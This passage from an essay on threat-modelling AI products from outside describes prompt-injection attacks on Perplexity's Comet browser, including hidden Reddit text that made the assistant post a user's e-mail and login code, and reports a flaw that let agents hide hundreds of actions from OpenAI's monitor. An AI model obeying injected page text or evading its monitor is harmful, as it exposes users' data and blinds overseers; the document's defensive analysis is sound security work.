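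Providers can enforce such terms by closing the account, without going to court. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator reproduced scenes from films. A threat modeller who loses an account also loses the saved tests and the history needed to notice later changes. Opening a second account to continue may break the terms again.

Computer-misuse law matters most when a test goes beyond the analyst's own account. Sending hostile mail to one's own test account is legally much safer than guessing the address of the provider's log server and trying to connect. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information from a computer don't violate the Act merely by obtaining it for an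 improper purpose. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing and doesn't apply in other countries.

Copyright law also restricts testing. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, unless an exemption applies. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other problems in generative AI. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress did not grant it. The Office acknowledged that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. An older exemption for good-faith security research still helps with an app on the analyst's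 own phone, but for a provider's servers it requires authorisation from their owner or operator.

Other people's interests limit testing even where the law doesn't. Testing whether huge attachments can exhaust the assistant's capacity risks slowing it down for everybody. The analyst should use two test accounts to check whether one customer can read another's mail, because reading a stranger's mail would itself be the harm. Iqbal and colleagues gave up a test of OpenAI's plugin review for a similar reason. The developer's consent wouldn't remove the problem, because it doesn't bind the company that runs the calendar service.

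### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two for AI research in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under the legal one, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, the developer would also protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for the researchers, or by offering a fair appeal.

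The second promise is needed because automated enforcement can close an account before anyone asks what its owner was doing. Independent vouching also addresses a weakness in promises that developers write alone. A company that decides who acted in good faith can withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it dislikes.

Some developers already protected people who looked for conventional security flaws. The clearest change came from OpenAI, which extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Adoption elsewhere is harder to judge. Most of the AI agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed had a bug bounty or similar programme, but a developer can pay for reports of certain flaws without protecting other research. The analyst has to check whether the rules cover the planned test, and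 whether they protect against account suspension as well as legal action.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two developers promised much deeper access in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to let independent observers evaluate its most powerful models from inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

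Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. Many employees can read source code and design documents, so a literal reading would include both. Anthropic adds that many details remain open and that there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have.

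OpenAI was more specific in November, when it announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of resources that includes source code and technical documentation. But assessors receive only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. The terms for individual projects, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower.

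| Organisation | Subject | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers |
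| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |

None of these entries mentions source code. According to Mother Jones, METR had said in October that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that assessors can talk only to approved staff. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The projects may well be valuable, but they give assessors less access than an employee has.

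They also cover a different subject from an outside threat model. OpenAI's initial assessments concern models in training and in use within the company, so even an assessor with complete access for that purpose might not learn where a deployed product sends its users' mail.

An earlier pilot came closer to threat modelling. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, which a customer could not have seen. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. This supports the claim by Casper and colleagues that code and documents help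 auditors find problems.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, but the public got only a broad summary. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes better terms, under which its team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported similar tension over trade secrets in both companies' negotiations with evaluators. An outside analyst may therefore learn that an embedded team reported a flaw but not which component had it, and so would have nothing new to add to the diagram.

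## The assumption that the developer will talk

Teams that follow the standard methods can settle many doubts by asking someone. Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm that companies hire to examine their software, starts a threat model by agreeing with the client on which components to include, reading the documentation and talking to the client at length. These talks also reveal assumptions that nobody had written down. The Threat Modeling Manifesto places people and collaboration above processes, methodologies and tools. An outside analyst can use the same methodologies and tools but usually has nobody at the company to work with.

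### What the conversation supplies

For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven large organisations. Threat modelling sessions there mainly involved the developers, the product owner (who sets the team's priorities) and an architect, usually with someone from the security team guiding them. The table lists what an analyst can learn from such people and what an outsider can use instead.

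| What dialogue supplies | Outsider's substitute | What the substitute misses |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Help pages, advertising, and the product's behaviour in use | Whether a surprising action is a fault or a design decision |
| Existing safeguards | Tests and public statements about protections | Safeguards that no test triggered, and the reasons for any gaps |
| Which assets matter | What users could lose, and what the law protects | Assets that users never see, such as the provider's own passwords |
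| Who accepts a risk | Terms of service, and the developer's answers to earlier reports | Whether anyone knowingly accepted the risk, and why |
| Who fixes it | A security contact or bug-bounty programme | Whether anyone has the job, and whether a fix is possible |

Suppose the e-mail assistant copies a colleague into a reply because the colleague took part in an earlier exchange. The developer may have designed it to do this, or the model may have made a mistake. The risk to the user is the same, but the developer would have to reconsider a feature in the first case and fix a fault in the second. An outsider who doesn't know which case applies can describe the risk well and still recommend the wrong remedy.

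An analyst can't tell from outside whether managers have knowingly accepted a risk or nobody has noticed it. But an analyst who works for the users isn't bound by the managers' decision and can keep the risk on the list.

Insiders' conversations have gaps too. Participants told Verreydt and colleagues that they seldom had up-to-date architectural documentation, so sessions often began with getting the diagram right. Incident responders rarely attended, although two participants thought responders could have said which weaknesses attackers were really using. When an organisation bought software, the team depended on what the supplier could tell them, and some suppliers provided much less detail than others.

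Knowing who should fix a problem doesn't guarantee a fix. The interviewees said follow-up was mostly ad hoc and depended on the product owner's priorities. One said their product owner didn't find the results exciting enough at the time. A developer could also fail to act on an outsider's report, and the outsider may never find out.

One of Shostack's tests for a finished threat model is whether everyone agrees that the diagram represents the system, and an outsider cannot get the developers to agree. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) explains that after a paid analysis, the client's team decides which of the diagrams, tables and lists to keep up to date. Nobody takes over maintenance of an outsider's threat model unless the analyst arranges it.

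### Assumptions that exclude threats

When nobody can answer a question during the analysis, analysts usually write down an assumption and carry on. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 of these assumptions from 96 threat models, 91 written by master's students and five by experts.

All the models covered the same online service, which generates documents such as invoices and payslips and delivers them by e-mail, online banking or post. The participants received a finished data-flow diagram and worked on paper for two and a half hours. To save time, they left out denial of service and elevation of privilege. The students had already worked on the system in an intensive course project, and 98% of participants agreed in the exit questionnaire that they knew it well enough to complete the task.

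The researchers then classified each assumption by its effect on the threat model.

| Effect of the assumption | Students (602 assumptions) | Experts (38 assumptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes threats | 58% | 74% |
| Explains why a threat applies | 24% | 18% |
| Changes a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| Unclear | 2% | 5% |

Overall, participants used 59% of their assumptions to exclude threats. For instance, one assumed that the company stored its encryption keys safely, which ruled out every threat that begins with a stolen key. The experts excluded threats this way more often than the students, but there were too few experts for a firm comparison. The time limit may have encouraged participants to narrow the task, although Van Landuyt and Joosen argue that companies work under similar time pressure.

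Only about 30% of the assumptions stated their effect on the threats. Most of the others gave only a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted". If the passwords later turned out not to be encrypted, the sheet of assumptions would not show which threats to reconsider. The researchers recommend recording both the condition and its effect, especially when an assumption excludes a threat.

The researchers looked for clearly implausible assumptions among the students' 602 and found 39. Nearly all of the 91 students thought they knew the system well enough, but 23 of them made at least one such assumption. One student assumed that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, though the reports showed whether a recipient had received or read a document. The researchers did not try to establish how many of the assumptions were true, and the number of false ones may be higher than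 39, because an assumption such as safe key storage can be plausible and still be wrong.

The same habit is riskier for an outside analyst, who has less information to base the assumptions on and no colleague to correct them. The participants made about four excluding assumptions each. If each assumption independently has a probability q of being false, the probability that at least one of four is false is

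1 − (1 − q)⁴

which is 19% for q = 5% and 68% for q = 25%. These values of q are invented, but they show how quickly the risk grows as the guesses get worse.

Wrongly excluding a threat is also harder to correct than wrongly including one. If an analyst publishes a threat to the provider's logs that encryption already prevents, the developer has a reason to say so. If the analyst leaves the threat out because they mistakenly assume the logs are encrypted, the developer has little reason to correct them, and readers won't know that anything is missing. Analysts should therefore exclude a threat based only on observations or specific public statements. An assumption can at most lower the threat's priority.

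### An assumption register

An assumption register is a list of what the analysis takes for granted, with the effect on the results if each item is false. Van Landuyt and Joosen describe a template of Shostack's that includes three fields for this purpose: "Impact if wrong", "Who to talk to" and "Who's following up". An outsider needs one more, for how to treat the threats while the question is still open. Three rows for the e-mail assistant might look like this:

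| Assumption | Impact if wrong | Whom to talk to | Who follows up | Until there is an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The logs do not contain the text of the user's mail | Anyone who can read the logs can read private messages | The provider's privacy contact | The analyst, one month after asking for the test account's data | Keep the threats of disclosure from the logs |
| The provider keeps no search index of the mailbox | Messages may survive after the user deletes them | The support desk | The analyst, by repeating the deleted-message test after each major update | Publish both versions of the diagram |
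| The filter checks incoming mail before the model reads it | A stranger's instructions reach the model unchecked | The developer's security contact | The analyst, whenever the wording or timing of refusals changes | Treat incoming mail as unfiltered |

In a company, the last person named in each row can speak to colleagues directly. An outside analyst has to follow up every item, and the "whom to talk to" entry may be an address that nobody answers. If several people share the analysis, each row should name one of them, or the register will stop being maintained when someone leaves.

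In the European Union, the analyst has some legal backing for asking the first question. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. The analyst can make this request for the test account. If the reply includes message text from the logs, the assumption is false. If it doesn't, the assumption is more likely to be true, but the company may have left something out.

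Developers may have a good reason not to answer the third question, since a precise description of a filter would help people avoid it. The analyst shouldn't treat a refusal as evidence that the filter is weak or missing.

A reply can also be wrong. The person at the support desk may know less about the mailbox index than the analyst does, and may be repeating the help page. The register should therefore record who replied, when, and what they claimed to know. It should also include whether the analyst may publish the reply, because readers can't check a private e-mail. If a later test contradicts the reply, the analyst can return to the same person with a more specific question.

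### Two analyses of one browser

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in assistant can read pages, search browsing history and operate the browser for the user. Two teams have published analyses of it, one hired by Perplexity and one working from outside, which makes a rare comparison possible.

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the hired team's work in April 2025, before the browser's launch. The team divided the system into two trust zones. The user's machine held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools carried data between the zones, and from this the team could see where a hostile web page might get private data out. The team then built several prompt injections. When a user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled,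 each injection sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

Brave, which makes another browser, looked at Comet for comparison while giving its own assistant similar abilities. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that began with hidden text in a Reddit comment. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the assistant collected the user's e-mail address and a one-time login code, then posted both as a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply could take over the user's Perplexity account. The attacker needed only the ability to post on Reddit.

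| | Trail of Bits | Brave |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Hired by Perplexity | Outside, with a rival product |
| Date of the work | April 2025, before launch | July and August 2025, after launch |
| Scope | The assistant and its tools, on the user's machine and Perplexity's servers | Instructions hidden in a page that the user asks the assistant to summarise |
| Root cause | Comet did not treat outside content as untrusted | Comet passed page text to the model without separating it from the user's request |
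| Fixes | Before launch, according to Perplexity's security lead | A first fix by 27 July; a later one seemed to work by 13 August |
| Retests | No dates given | 28 July, 13 August, and again after publication |

The two teams identify almost exactly the same root cause, and both recommend keeping the user's instructions separate from outside content and limiting the assistant's powers. The outside team therefore didn't need to talk to the developer to reach the main diagnosis, at least for this weakness.

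Chaikin and Sahib state as a fact that the browser did not distinguish the page from the request, but their demonstration shows only that the assistant obeyed text from the page. A browser that labelled the page as untrusted could behave the same way if its model ignored the label. An outside analyst should therefore mark the missing separation as "inferred" in the diagram, unless they have seen the model's input.

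The hired team's clearest advantage was timing. Perplexity could act on its findings before the public had Comet, whereas people were already using the browser when Brave found its attack. The hired team also had a client to receive its recommendations, while Brave had to make contact by sending a report and then check for itself whether each fix worked.

Brave's timeline gives unusual detail about that process. Brave reported the attack on 25 July, and Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix within two days. A retest on 28 July showed that the fix was incomplete, so Brave sent more details. On 11 August Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication, and on 13 August a further test suggested that Perplexity had fixed the vulnerability. Brave published on 20 August, 26 days after the report. It later added that more testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this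 kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again.

A single retest in which an attack fails can also prove little. One of the hired team's prompt injections contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant identified the text as fraudulent and ignored it. Someone who retested only the corrected version might have concluded that Perplexity had fixed the flaw. Any retest has to include the original wording as well as new ones.

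Perplexity's security lead credits Trail of Bits with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave nevertheless demonstrated an attack of the same general kind in July. Neither account explains how the earlier gaps relate to the later attack, so the comparison can't show whether the hired audit missed something. It also can't rank the two approaches, because the teams examined different versions of the browser at different times.

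PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Brave notified Perplexity of another attack on 2 October and published the details on 21 October. The attack used text in a screenshot that was too faint for people to see. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed an industry-wide risk rather than a single case of bad practice. He adds that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. If so, an outsider's advice about one developer's product can also help other developers.

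### Disclosure as a late conversation

Disclosure means telling the people responsible about a flaw, usually before telling the public. It is often an outside analyst's first conversation with the developer, and it happens after most of the analysis is done. The developer's reply can still improve the threat model by confirming a hidden part, correcting a wrong inference or explaining an existing safeguard.

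The developer's reply may also change over time. The security company ActiveFence found that hidden instructions could make Perplexity's Comet browser show phishing links. According to an update to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025), Perplexity reassessed the flaw after the first disclosure and classified it as more serious. An analyst should therefore date the developer's reply and allow for a revision.

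Iqbal and colleagues had less success with their study of ChatGPT plugins. OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that they thought the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk, and that OpenAI should take them seriously. OpenAI also suggested using a different channel to report problems with the model itself, such as false statements and ignored instructions, and the researchers did.

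OpenAI and the researchers may have disagreed partly about whose risk mattered. OpenAI's answer was about the platform, while the largest groups of plugins in the study could manipulate users, collect their data or take over their accounts elsewhere. The researchers don't report why OpenAI reached its judgement. They learned about OpenAI's priorities from the conversation but not about its safeguards, so they had no new facts about the system with which to revise their analysis.

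They also contacted the plugin makers. At least one had already reported its problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, but OpenAI had not. That maker knew its own plugin from the inside and did business on OpenAI's platform, and still couldn't get the platform changed. The e-mail assistant's developer could face a similar problem if it depended on a model supplier to repair a weakness.

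*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that reporting of AI flaws lags far behind reporting of ordinary software flaws. It proposes a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers, so that developers can reproduce and sort reports more easily. It also calls on developers to accept reports of a broad range of flaws and to offer a safe harbour to the people who report them. Its third proposal is a way to pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect, because the same attack often works on several companies' models. Under such an arrangement, Brave's report might have reached other makers of AI browsers at the same time as it reached Perplexity.

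Bug bounties cover only part of this. Google's reward programme for AI products, announced in October 2025, covers attacks that alter a victim's account or expose private data. It excludes jailbreaks and complaints about the content of a model's answers, which Google prefers to receive through the products' feedback tools. Under similar rules, the developer of the e-mail assistant would probably accept a report that a stranger could plant a false telephone number in the assistant's memory, but might well reject the conditional finding about the cancelled meeting.

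Most entries in an outside threat model are of this second sort, since the analyst hasn't demonstrated them and may have no way to. Sending the whole list to a bug-bounty programme would annoy the people who sort the reports and probably achieve little. It is better to report the demonstrated attacks through the official channel and send the open questions from the assumption register separately, starting with those whose answers would change the most threats. A developer can answer "Do the logs contain the text of messages?" more easily than a complaint that the product lacks accountability.

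### The case for distance

Working without the developer also has advantages. One organisation in the Dutch study hired an outside expert to introduce threat modelling, and an interviewee valued having someone who "does not have the bias of the organization and its processes". This only partly supports the case for outside analysts, because the expert worked within the organisation and could ask questions there. But it suggests that some insiders consider their colleagues' familiarity with the system a handicap.

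Another interviewee told Verreydt and colleagues that it is dangerous to assume another team will deal with a problem. An outsider who knows nothing about the other team is less likely to make that assumption. One participant in the study by Van Landuyt and Joosen assumed that all the company's employees had strong passwords because they had received password training. An outsider could not rely on that training and would keep password guessing in the threat model.

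An analyst who works independently of the developer can also decide what to publish. Brave set its own publication date and amended its post when new tests contradicted the earlier result. Readers of the hired team's account have only the client's word that it closed the gaps, because the account gives no dates or retest results. A hired team can publish good evidence, but the client usually has some say in what appears.

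Brave is independent of Perplexity but competes with it, and its post on Comet's weaknesses also promotes the safety of Brave's own browser. The hired team's similar diagnosis is reassuring because that team had no rival browser to sell. Most outside analyses have no second study to compare them with, so readers need to know who paid for the work and whether they can repeat the tests.

Outsiders inherit beliefs too, usually from other products they have studied. An analyst who has just examined an assistant with a search index may expect the next assistant to have one. Talking to the developer could correct that belief, but could also replace it with the developer's mistaken belief about the product.

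The analyst can get some of the benefit of both working independently and talking to the developer by doing the independent work first. Before contacting the developer, the analyst saves a dated copy of the diagram, threat list and assumption register, then records every later change alongside the answer that prompted it. If the developer of the e-mail assistant says that the filter checks incoming mail before the model reads it, the analyst can check this by repeating the trigger-phrase test with mail from the second address.

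## How complete and reliable an outside analysis can be

A finished list of threats can contain some that aren't real and omit others that are. Let T be the number of real threats on the list, F the number of listed threats that aren't real, and M the number of real threats the analyst missed. Then

correctness = T ÷ (T + F)

completeness = T ÷ (T + M)

Researchers usually call completeness recall and reliability precision. To measure them, they need a rule for which threats count as real, since a threat is only a possible event. In their study of STRIDE, Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as real if it matched an entry in Microsoft's published threat trees, applied to the system under the stated security assumptions, and came with a realistic description of the attack.

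An analyst can estimate correctness, the fraction of listed threats that are real, by checking entries, because it depends only on what is on the list. Suppose an outsider lists 40 threats to the e-mail assistant and finds enough evidence to settle 15 of them, 12 as real and 3 as not. The other 25 concern the logs and other parts that outsiders can't inspect. Correctness then lies between 30% (12/40) and about 93% (37/40), and the range narrows with each further entry the analyst settles.

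Completeness depends on M, and nothing on the list limits the size of M. Insiders have this problem too, but they can search the code for parts missing from their diagram.

### How much students missed with full documentation

Scandariato and colleagues asked 57 master's students, in teams of three to five, to apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system for newspapers. The documentation was about 50 pages long and included the business goals, 30 use cases and architecture diagrams. The teams started in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish. In the first two years of the study, the system had no authentication, logging or encryption. In the third year, the teams added authentication and authorisation before looking for threats.

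| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students (teams) | 41 (10) | 16 (4) |
| Average size of the diagram, in elements | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Average working hours per team | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Correctness | 81% | 76% |
| Completeness | 36% | 31% |

The rate of 1.8 threats an hour excludes the time teams spent writing the threats up. Including that time halves the rate. In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed only 2, though it also reported the most incorrect ones, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that worked longer did not find more threats.

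The students rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers concluded that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that had more trouble identifying threats tended to identify more of them, so an analyst's confidence is a poor guide to completeness.

Even 36% may overstate how complete the analyses were. The researchers measured completeness against the entries in Microsoft's threat trees, so they did not count a real threat as missed if the trees lacked that kind of threat. They also gave a team full credit for a kind of threat once the team had reported one instance of it. A team that mentioned eavesdropping on one data flow did not have to find the other flows open to eavesdropping.

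### What the study implies for outsiders

An outside analyst can miss threats to the parts on the diagram, as the students did, and also miss parts altogether. These losses multiply:

completeness = share of real threats that concern parts on the diagram × share of those that the analyst finds

One of the earlier analysts of the e-mail assistant left out the content filter and the logs, and so asked only 54 of the 69 STRIDE questions, or 78%. If the real threats were spread evenly over the questions, and this analyst found 36% of the threats covered by those 54, completeness would be 0.78 × 0.36, or about 28%. For the students, the first factor was close to 1 because the researchers judged their diagrams correct.

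Correctness would probably be lower too. The students knew which protections the system lacked, but an outsider doesn't, and so has to keep threats that a hidden protection may already prevent.

The study is only indirect evidence about outsiders. Its participants were new to threat modelling, and an experienced analyst might miss less. The participants worked from documents, whereas an outsider can test a running product and may find undocumented behaviour. The system contained no language model, so the figures don't measure how easily people overlook a prompt injection.

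No published experiment appears to have given insiders and outsiders the same AI system and compared their threat lists. The two analyses of the Comet browser come closest, but the teams examined different versions at different times. A proper comparison would give both groups the same version in the same weeks, and people with access to the code would then judge the combined list without knowing which group had contributed each item. They could still measure each group's completeness only against the threats that anyone in the experiment had found.

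### What diagrams contribute

A data-flow diagram might help readers of a published threat model judge the threats it lists. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* by having 98 students in two countries judge a list that mixed actual threats with fabricated ones. Some students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between parts in the order they occur. These students considered the data-flow diagram the more useful of the two, but having it in addition to the sequence diagram made no significant difference to how well they judged the threats.

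The sequence diagram may already have given the experiment's participants what they needed. An outsider can rarely draw one for a hosted product, because it requires knowing the order of messages between hidden parts. A data-flow diagram might therefore matter more to an outsider's readers, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

Schneider and colleagues did find a benefit, but their 24 students had the different task of establishing facts about an application. The diagram raised the average score by 41% (p = 0.0025). It helped most when students had to list one service's outgoing connections, doubling the average score from 0.875 to 1.75 out of 2. It barely helped them identify the service that handled authorisation, probably because that service had "auth" in its name.

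The students' evidence scored no better with the diagram, averaging 2.71 points out of 9 compared with 3.08 without it. Many evidently took answers from the diagram without checking them against the code, which was safe only because the diagram came from that code.

Outside analysts know least about a system's connections, so readers of their diagrams need more warning. Analysts should mark the evidence grades on the diagram as well as in the table beside it, for example by using dashed lines for inferred and assumed flows.

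### Estimating what two analysts missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing a first catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Two analysts can apply the same method, called capture–recapture, to their threat lists.

Suppose one finds 24 threats and the other 18, with 12 in common. Together they have found 24 + 18 − 12 = 30. The first analyst found 12 of the second's 18 threats, or two-thirds. If the first analyst also found two-thirds of all the threats, then

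estimated total = 24 × 18 ÷ 12 = 36

The estimated total is 36 threats, which suggests that six are missing from both lists and that the combined list of 30 is 83% complete. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval that extends to about 43 threats in total.

The calculation assumes that the analysts worked independently, that all threats were equally easy to find, and that both lists contain only real threats. It also assumes that someone can tell when two differently worded entries describe the same threat.

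Outsiders are likely to break the second assumption because the same parts of the system are hidden from all of them. Suppose the assistant has another 20 real threats, involving backups, staff access and other things that neither analyst could observe or thought to assume. Neither list would include them, so the figures of 24, 18 and 12 and the estimate of 36 would stay the same. But the true total would be 56, and the combined list would be only 54% complete.

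Analysts can also share habits. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, cite earlier findings that experts cover the STRIDE types fairly evenly, while non-experts report a lot of tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Two non-experts' lists could therefore overlap heavily because both neglected spoofing and repudiation, and a larger overlap lowers the estimated total.

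Other errors push the estimate up. If nobody matched three of the 12 shared threats across the two lists, the overlap would fall to nine and the estimate would rise to 48. False threats that appear on only one list also raise it, as does an agreement that one analyst will cover privacy and the other security. The estimate is therefore not a guaranteed minimum. It is most useful as a warning. If it is far above the number found, and someone has matched the entries carefully, the analysts should keep looking, but an estimate close to the number found should not reassure them much.

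Two analysts can reduce their shared blind spots by working from different evidence. One might capture the app's traffic while the other reads the privacy policy and the list of subprocessors. Each should draw a separate diagram of the system, because two people who start from the same diagram will both miss threats to any part it leaves out.

### Language models as threat modellers

A language model can produce a threat list in minutes, which makes it attractive to an outsider working alone. Grofsky's (2025) tool AegisShield is meant for organisations with few security specialists. The user answers questions about the application, such as how sensitive its data is, how people sign in, and which databases and programming languages it uses. The tool adds public information about known vulnerabilities, and a model then writes three threats for each STRIDE category.

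Grofsky tested the tool on 15 published case studies containing 243 threats written by experts. The tool ran 30 times on each case and generated 18 threats per run, or 8,100 in all. Software scored how close each generated threat was in meaning to the experts' threats of the same type, with 1 as the top score. A run succeeded if at least one of its threats scored 0.7 or more, and the goal was for more than half of the runs on each case to succeed.

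This test is lenient, because the case studies averaged about 16 expert threats each and a run could match one, miss the other 15, add 17 false threats and still succeed. The result can show that the tool writes threats resembling those of experts, but it doesn't measure correctness or completeness. The fixed quota of 18 threats is another problem, because a simple system gets as many as a complicated one.

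Grofsky also reports success in 85.4% of attempts to link the generated threats to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. But a real technique may not apply to the system being analysed. The generated threats were shorter than the experts' (a median of 13 words against 21) and relied on general terms such as "vulnerability", "cloud" and "unauthorized access". Threats that vague fit almost any product, so it is hard to show that they don't apply.

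The greater danger for an outsider is that the tool will add plausible parts that the system does not have. The analyst of the e-mail assistant doesn't know which database the provider uses, and if they guess to complete the form, the tool may return threats specific to the guessed database. A language model working only from the help pages might add a vector database because similar products have one. Reference architectures cause the same mistake, but the analyst can see the extra box on a diagram, whereas in a language model's output the part may first appear in the middle of a fluent paragraph about an attack.

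Grofsky rated each case study from 1 to 5 on how fully it supplied the details the tool needed, generally giving a 3 when a reader could infer a detail that the text did not state. Outsiders could rate their own answers this way before running such a tool, and discount any threat that depends on a low-rated answer.

Other tools would reduce the guessing by using better sources, but those sources are mostly internal. ThreMoLIA, which Jedrzejewski and colleagues proposed in 2025, would retrieve a company's existing threat models and architecture records. Its initial support came from an early trial of ChatGPT on one simple application. The 2026 privacy method by Savaliya and colleagues also relies on system documentation, and it doesn't require data flow entries to be labelled as fact or guess.

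A human reviewer may not catch the errors. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, language models are persuasive because they sound confident, and judging their output takes some skill in threat modelling. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) gives early evidence of the problem. In the pilot, 41 master's students judged ten threats in each of two scenarios, one about updating code on GitHub and the other about deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running applications on many machines. Half of the threats were false. The students had a data-flow diagram, advice from GPT-3.5 Turbo, both or neither.

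| Help available | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | False threats accepted, out of 10 | Correctness of accepted threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 70% |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% |
| Model's advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the averages. Students with the model's advice accepted more real threats and more false ones, and all of them followed its first answer. The groups had only about ten students each, so the order of the rows may be partly due to chance, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is far weaker than current models. The pilot is better evidence of how much the students deferred to the model than of the error rate of today's tools.

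An outsider can still use a language model to look for omissions. The analyst should first finish a list without it, then link every threat the model generates to the part of the diagram it concerns and the evidence for that part. If the part isn't on the diagram, the threat becomes a question to investigate. Two analysts who consult the same model should not use capture–recapture on the results, because some of their overlap will come from the model.

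### Reporting results that others can check

Readers can't rely on a threat list as a whole if a demonstrated attack looks the same as a guess about the logs. An outside analyst should therefore separate threats into three categories:

- Confirmed: the analyst, or someone else whose evidence is public, has shown the event happening in the stated version of the product.
- Plausible: everything the threat requires is observed or documented, but nobody has shown that it works.
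- Conditional: the threat exists only if something the analyst has inferred or assumed is true.

An analyst who tries and fails to demonstrate a threat can still list it as plausible, noting the number of attempts. Questions that the analyst couldn't answer even conditionally belong in a separate list.

Each entry should also state what observation would refute it. The table shows one entry of each kind for the e-mail assistant, assuming the planted telephone number reached the memory.

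| Category | Threat | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | An outside sender can write to the assistant's memory | The same number appears in the memory of a test account that never received the message |
| Plausible | A stranger's message can make the assistant send mail in the user's name | The assistant cannot send anything until the user confirms it, whatever prompted the message |
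| Conditional | If the logs contain message text, anyone who can read the logs can read private mail | An inspection of the logs finds no message text |

The first refutation would show that the number had come from somewhere other than the stranger's message. If the attack stopped working a month later, the finding would still hold for the version tested, and the analyst would add the date of the change. Further failed attempts would not refute the second threat, because after n failures the success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Only the provider, or someone it gives access, can make the third observation. It is still worth stating, so that the provider knows what evidence would remove the threat from the list.

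This requirement also exposes entries that are too vague to publish. "The provider may mishandle personal data" could apply to any company, and no observation would refute it. The analyst should name the data, the part of the system and the kind of mishandling, or drop the entry.

Whether a threat is classed as false or conditional can depend on what the analyst can see. In Mbaka and Tuma's pilot, one of the false threats was that an attacker without privileges could submit code to a GitHub repository. They classed it as false because the repository's owner can set protection rules that prevent this. An outsider who couldn't see whether the owner had set those rules would have to report the threat as conditional.

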